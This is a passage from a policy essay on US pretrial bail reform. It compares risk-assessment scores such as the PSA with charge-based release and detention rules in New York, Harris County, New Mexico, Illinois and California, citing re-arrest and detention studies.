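Massachusetts is probably closer to a state without a tool. The researchers from Harvard and MIT wrote to its legislators in 2017 about a bill that would have required one, but the reform law that passed the next year left that requirement out. Since 2017, judges there have had to consider what a defendant can afford. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) describes a Harvard Kennedy School report that found pretrial detention then fell by 40 percent for white people and 3.1 percent for Black people. Changes in arrests or charges could explain some of this difference, but it suggests that racial gaps won't necessarily close when courts do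 without scores.

Courts that give up a tool may also lose a way to reduce jail populations. In *Ten Years of Advancing Safety and Justice*, the CUNY Institute for State and Local Governance judges that using tools to guide release has probably reduced jail populations more than any other change in practice, especially where courts also expanded supervision. It adds that researchers still need to find out how much the tools contributed.

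### New York's list of charges

In January 2020, New York ended cash bail and pretrial detention for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. New York City kept its risk tool, though judges often ignore its recommendations, and state law lets pretrial agencies elsewhere use such tools too. But judges could not jail anyone because of a score if the charge was covered by the reform. New York is therefore a fairly good test of the critics' proposal to release most people by rule, even though the state still had risk tools.

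The Data Collaborative for Justice, a research center at John Jay College, has studied the results in several ways. For Data Collaborative for Justice's *Testing the Long-Term Impact of Bail Reform Across New York State*, researchers compared people released after July 2020 with similar people who had bail set or were jailed before the reform. They followed both groups for 50 months. The results for charges that no longer allowed bail in New York City were:

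| New arrest within 50 months | Released under the reform | Similar people before the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Any offense | 57% | 66% |
| Felony | 33% | 40% |
| Violent felony | 20% | 25% |

In the suburbs and upstate, the change had no effect. Most of the 50 months would fall after a typical case had ended, so these figures reflect the lasting effects of jail and bail more than behavior before trial. The two groups were also followed over different years, and the pandemic changed crime and policing.

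A second study, Data Collaborative for Justice's *Examining the System-Wide Effect of Eliminating Bail in New York City*, compared charges the reform covered with charges it did not, before and after, and found no change in re-arrests. The two results may be compatible. Stephen Koppel, who worked on the research, told the Amsterdam News that before the reform, judges in the city had set bail or ordered detention in only about 21 percent of cases. A drop of nine points among people in those cases would lower the overall rate by only about two points, which could easily go undetected in a study of all cases.

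Outside the city, judges had set bail or detained people in about 41 percent of cases, so the law changed more there. The Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) compared changes in re-arrest for the affected charges with changes for charges that still allowed bail, so an equal rise in both would not count as an effect of the reform. Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Did Not Increase Recidivism, Study Finds* (2025) reports no overall change in re-arrests within six months, before cases were resolved. Re-arrests rose temporarily in a small high-risk group.

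The 50-month study found a similar split. People with no recent arrests tended to do better under the reform, while people with a recent criminal history, especially a recent arrest for a violent felony, tended to do worse. A writer in City Journal thinks the research fits what critics of the reform have long argued.

This is probably the best argument for scores to come out of New York. A list of charges ignores a person's record, which supplies most of the points in the PSA. But a legislature can add a fact about the record to a rule without adopting a tool, as New York did within months. The amendments of July 2020 let judges set bail when both the current charge and an earlier pending charge involve harm to a person or property. Davis Vanguard quotes the researchers as saying that such changes "effectively ended New York's solely charge-based restriction" on bail.

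The amended rule is a very short checklist that nobody had to validate. Under it, the 21-year-old shoplifting suspect would probably still go home, because his pending charge is for drug possession. If that charge were for another theft, a judge could set bail.

### Harris County's misdemeanor rule

Harris County, Texas, also releases most people by rule, but only in misdemeanor cases. A federal court found that the county's cash bail system made poverty worse without meaningfully improving safety or court attendance. The county settled the case in 2019 with a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement that lets most people charged with misdemeanors leave jail without paying. The county is listed among the places that use the PSA, but for most misdemeanors, whether someone must pay no longer depends on how a judge interprets a score.

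The rule's effect on crime is hard to determine. *Bail Reform and Crime* (Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, 2023), which covers Harris County, compared violent crime in 11 places in the year before and the year after bail reforms. Violent crime fell in six places, either by more than the national average or while the national average rose. It rose in four while the national average fell, and in one it rose by less than the average. Local crime changes for many reasons, so these mixed results are roughly what one would expect if bail reform had little effect. The review also includes New Jersey, where the PSA was part of the reform, so it doesn't separate places with tools from places without them.

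### A list of charges is a formula too

Replacing a score with a list of charges does not avoid the problem of defining risk. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023) write in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?* that "many laws are algorithms by another name". A **rebuttable presumption** of dangerousness tells the court to treat everyone who meets some condition, such as a violent felony charge, as dangerous unless the defense shows otherwise. Legislators who write one choose inputs and a cut-off, as a tool's designers do, but usually don't check how often the prediction comes true.

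New Mexico legislators proposed several such presumptions in 2021 and 2022. Moore and colleagues tested them on 15,134 people charged with felonies between July 2017 and June 2021 in Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque. The courts had released all of them under the existing system, in which prosecutors must prove that a person is dangerous. They counted how many people each presumption would have jailed and how many of those faced a new charge before their cases ended. The county has used the PSA since 2017, so the researchers could test its scores the same way. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

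| Whom the rule would jail | People | No new charge | New violent felony charge | People jailed for each one with a new violent felony charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone released | 15,134 | 82% | 3% | 33 |
| Charged with a first-degree felony | 136 | 89% | 3% | 34 |
| Charged with a violent felony | 5,986 | 86% | 4% | 26 |
| Broadest 2022 bill | 9,501 | 80% | 4% | 27 |
| Three or more violent convictions | 970 | 77% | 5% | 21 |
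| Top PSA score for new arrest | 1,179 | 71% | 5% | 21 |
| Top PSA score and violence flag | 453 | 71% | 7% | 15 |

(Moore and colleagues call the figures in the "no new charge" column false-positive rates, which is not the usual meaning of the term.)

People charged with a violent felony were less likely than average to face any new charge. The broadest bill covered serious violent charges, firearm charges, past missed court dates and past violations of release conditions. It would have jailed nearly two-thirds of the people the courts had released and been barely more accurate than jailing people at random.

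The PSA did better than the charge-based rules, but not well enough to justify detention. Even the strictest PSA rule would have jailed 15 people for each one who faced a new violent felony charge, and missed 425 of the 455 people who faced one. Its likelihood ratio for that outcome was about 2.3, compared with about 1.3 for a violent felony charge alone.

The lack of outcomes for people in jail matters little here, because legislators wanted to detain people whom judges were releasing, and their outcomes could be observed. The researchers assumed that every presumption would lead to detention. In practice, the defense would rebut some presumptions, which would help if judges released the right people.

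The researchers also calculated that jailing everyone charged with a violent felony would have prevented about 3 percent of the county's violent felony cases, and jailing every felony defendant about 5 percent. A spokesperson for the governor responded that nearly 100 defendants had been charged with new violent felonies while on release, each with a victim and a family. That fairly describes the harm of release, but the same argument would support jailing everyone.

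These results are a serious problem for replacing scores with a list of charges that leads to detention, but much less of a problem for a list that leads to release. Of the 9,148 people whose charges were not violent felonies, 2.5 percent later faced a violent felony charge, so releasing them all by rule would not have been especially risky. A list can also be justified without prediction, because limiting detention to serious charges keeps the state from jailing people over minor ones. That limit was one of the safeguards the Supreme Court relied on in *Salerno*.

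### Illinois ends cash bail but keeps the scores

Illinois combines a list of charges with full hearings. Its Pretrial Fairness Act ended cash bail on September 18, 2023, after the state's supreme court upheld it five to two, according to NPR Illinois' *Illinois Supreme Court upholds law eliminating cash bail* (2023). The Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning criminal law*, a bill that would add a drug offense to the list, reprints the detention rules. The law presumes everyone eligible for release. To detain someone for danger, prosecutors must show by clear and convincing evidence that the person committed a listed offense and poses a "real and present threat" on the facts of the case. They must also show that no conditions of release would be enough. The accused has a right to a lawyer and can call and question witnesses, though both sides may summarize their evidence instead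 of presenting it in full.

For flight, prosecutors must show a high likelihood of "willful flight to avoid prosecution". These definitions are much narrower than the outcomes the tools predict, but their effect depends on how strictly judges interpret and apply them.

The Act does not ban risk tools. The Illinois General Assembly's *Determining the amount of bail and conditions of release* lets courts use a regularly validated tool to choose conditions of release, but not as the sole basis for detention. The court must show the defense how the scoring works, and the accused can challenge the tool's validity. The Assembly's *Statewide risk-assessment tool* lets the state's supreme court adopt one tool for every county, but defines such a tool as one that reduces missed court dates or prevents crime. Read literally, that would exclude most existing tools, which only predict those things. The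 Bail Project, a nonprofit that pays bail for people who can't afford it, supported the end of cash bail, but its *Bail Project Responds to the Passage of the Illinois Pretrial Fairness Act* called the law a missed opportunity to take a stand against pretrial algorithms.

Risk tools remain in use in Illinois. Staff in Cook County, which includes Chicago, use the PSA to guide judges, according to Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice's *Changing Landscapes* (2026). Elsewhere in the state, a report form from the Illinois Office of Statewide Pretrial Services includes a domestic-assault score that estimates the chance of new violence within five years. Few cases last nearly that long, so the estimate overstates the risk before trial.

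The network's volunteers watched 167 detention hearings in Cook County in May and June 2025. WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026) reports that 30.5 percent of the defendants had low PSA scores, and that judges jailed or electronically monitored 80.4 percent of that group, or about 41 of 51 people. Gun possession was the most common charge, in about two-thirds of cases. Nearly a third of gun possession cases end in dismissal or acquittal, according to the volunteers' report.

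Some of the 41 decisions may have been right, because prosecutors had already selected these cases as dangerous and a person with a clean record can get a low score despite a serious charge. But a low score gave defendants little protection, even at a hearing with a lawyer. Judges ordered detention in 73.8 percent of the hearings the volunteers watched. The prosecutors' figure is lower, at about 64 percent of requests in 2025, according to the Chicago Reader article quoted by Miller (2026) in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*.

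### What Illinois achieved

Jail populations fell at first, then rose again. *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) found that the average jail population fell by 14 percent in Cook and other urban counties in the law's first year, and by 25 percent in rural ones. By July 2025, the number of people in jail awaiting trial was still lower statewide than before the law, but higher in Cook County and a few other large counties.

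The law was the same in these counties, so much of the difference must come from how people used it. *The PFA at One Year* (Griffin 2024) reports that prosecutors asked for detention in 15 percent of eligible cases in one county and 95 percent in another. Cook County's current chief prosecutor requires her staff to seek detention for certain gun charges. A careful hearing can filter these requests only if judges are willing to refuse them.

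The total number of people in jail or under pretrial supervision rose by 17 percent statewide, and the number under supervision in rural counties more than doubled. Olson and colleagues attribute much of the rural growth to a new state office that made supervision available to judges who previously couldn't order it. Supervision is better than jail, but someone who breaks a condition of release can be jailed even if the original charge did not allow detention.

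Court attendance does not seem to have collapsed. In the first nine months, judges in 75 counties issued warrants for missed hearings on 5 percent of more than 28,000 court dates, according to Capitol News Illinois. That rate is per hearing, so it can't be compared with the per-case rates researchers use to test the tools. If each person had five hearings and a 5 percent chance of a warrant at each, about 23 percent would get at least one. Griffin reports that warrants did not increase in the first year and that crime fell, but adds that crime might have fallen further without the law.

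Three years after the Pretrial Fairness Act took effect, its supporters and critics cite different figures. Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) says pretrial jailing is down statewide and judges spend more time on each case. In *Three things to know three years later*, written for a think tank critical of the law, Tabor and Kapoor (2026) point to a rise in new charges in Cook County while crime fell nationally. But new charges partly reflect what prosecutors do, and the county now lets police file some felony gun charges without a prosecutor's approval. Better data might settle part of this dispute. Civil rights lawyers sued in June 2026 because the state had not published the pretrial data the Act requires, according to Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice's *Accessing Pretrial Freedom*.

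### How California rejected scores and kept money bail

California's legislature took the opposite approach in 2018 with Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. Courts would have released most people arrested for misdemeanors within hours, and staff would have scored most of the rest. Those with low scores would have gone home, and those with high scores would have waited in jail for a judge. Moore and colleagues note that the law also created a presumption of dangerousness for defendants "assessed as high risk", which is close to the use of scores that their study found so inaccurate.

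The bail industry gathered enough signatures to put the law on hold and send it to the voters. Civil rights groups opposed it too, including the American Civil Liberties Union's California branches, which feared that scores would keep people in jail and reproduce racial bias. In November 2020, about 56 percent of voters rejected the law in a referendum, Proposition 25.

Among the opponents, bail agents wanted to keep money bail, while civil rights groups wanted to end it without adopting risk scores. A yes-or-no vote could not satisfy both, and the bail agents got their way. Counties could still use risk tools, and Los Angeles County is listed among the places with the PSA. Supporters of abandonment should take this seriously, because a campaign against a tool can succeed and leave in place the system that the tool was meant to replace.

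Bail agents have a financial interest in the dispute because they lose a customer whenever a court releases someone based on a risk score or a rule. They typically charge a nonrefundable fee, often 10 percent of the bail, and promise to pay the court the full sum if the person doesn't return. They argue that this gives the agent and the client's family a reason to make sure the client appears.

Bail agents have also used the critics' research. The Professional Bondsmen of Texas blog post *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments; 27 Leading Researchers Raise Grave Concerns* summarizes the 2019 statement and quotes its recommendation to turn to "other reforms", without saying what those reforms might be. The researchers' technical objections are no weaker because bail agents repeat them, but they do not support money bail.

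### The politics since August 2025

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "cashless bail". It directed the attorney general to list states and local governments that had largely ended cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety, and federal agencies to identify funds they could withhold from those governments. The order applies whether or not a place uses risk scores, so New Jersey, which nearly ended money bail and uses the PSA statewide, faces the same risk of losing funds as a place that releases people without a tool.

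The next day, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton asked a federal judge to end the Harris County decree (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*). Four of the county's misdemeanor judges later joined him. Paxton argued that the decree conflicted with a 2021 state law that requires people accused of violent crimes to pay cash to leave jail and a 2025 state law that limits who can get low-cost or cashless bail. He also cited a 2023 federal appeals court ruling that federal courts should generally stay out of pending state prosecutions.

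On October 5, 2026, Judge Lee Rosenthal refused to end the decree because the requests to do so came years after the appeals court's 2023 decision. The ruling leaves the policy in place, but it is based on timing, so it gives other counties little protection. After the 2023 decision, people jailed elsewhere in Texas would probably find it much harder to win a similar order in federal court.

North Carolina went further after a man with a long history of contact with police killed a Ukrainian woman in 2025. According to Shang, legislators eliminated release on recognizance and extended the presumption against release to more charges. These rules rely on charge-based predictions of the kind that Moore and colleagues found inaccurate, and a single case can't show how often such predictions would be right.

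The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach, banning AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not apply to American courts, and even in Europe it would probably not cover most bail scores. A judge who also weighs the evidence and hears from lawyers does not rely solely on a profile, although the Act separately regulates many such tools as high-risk systems. A score for missed court dates does not ordinarily predict a crime, and a simple points table like the PSA might not count as AI under the Act. The ban would fit best if courts kept people in jail solely because a machine-learning system predicted they would commit a crime. Illinois already forbids courts to detain anyone based solely on a tool's prediction of crime, whether or not the tool counts as AI.
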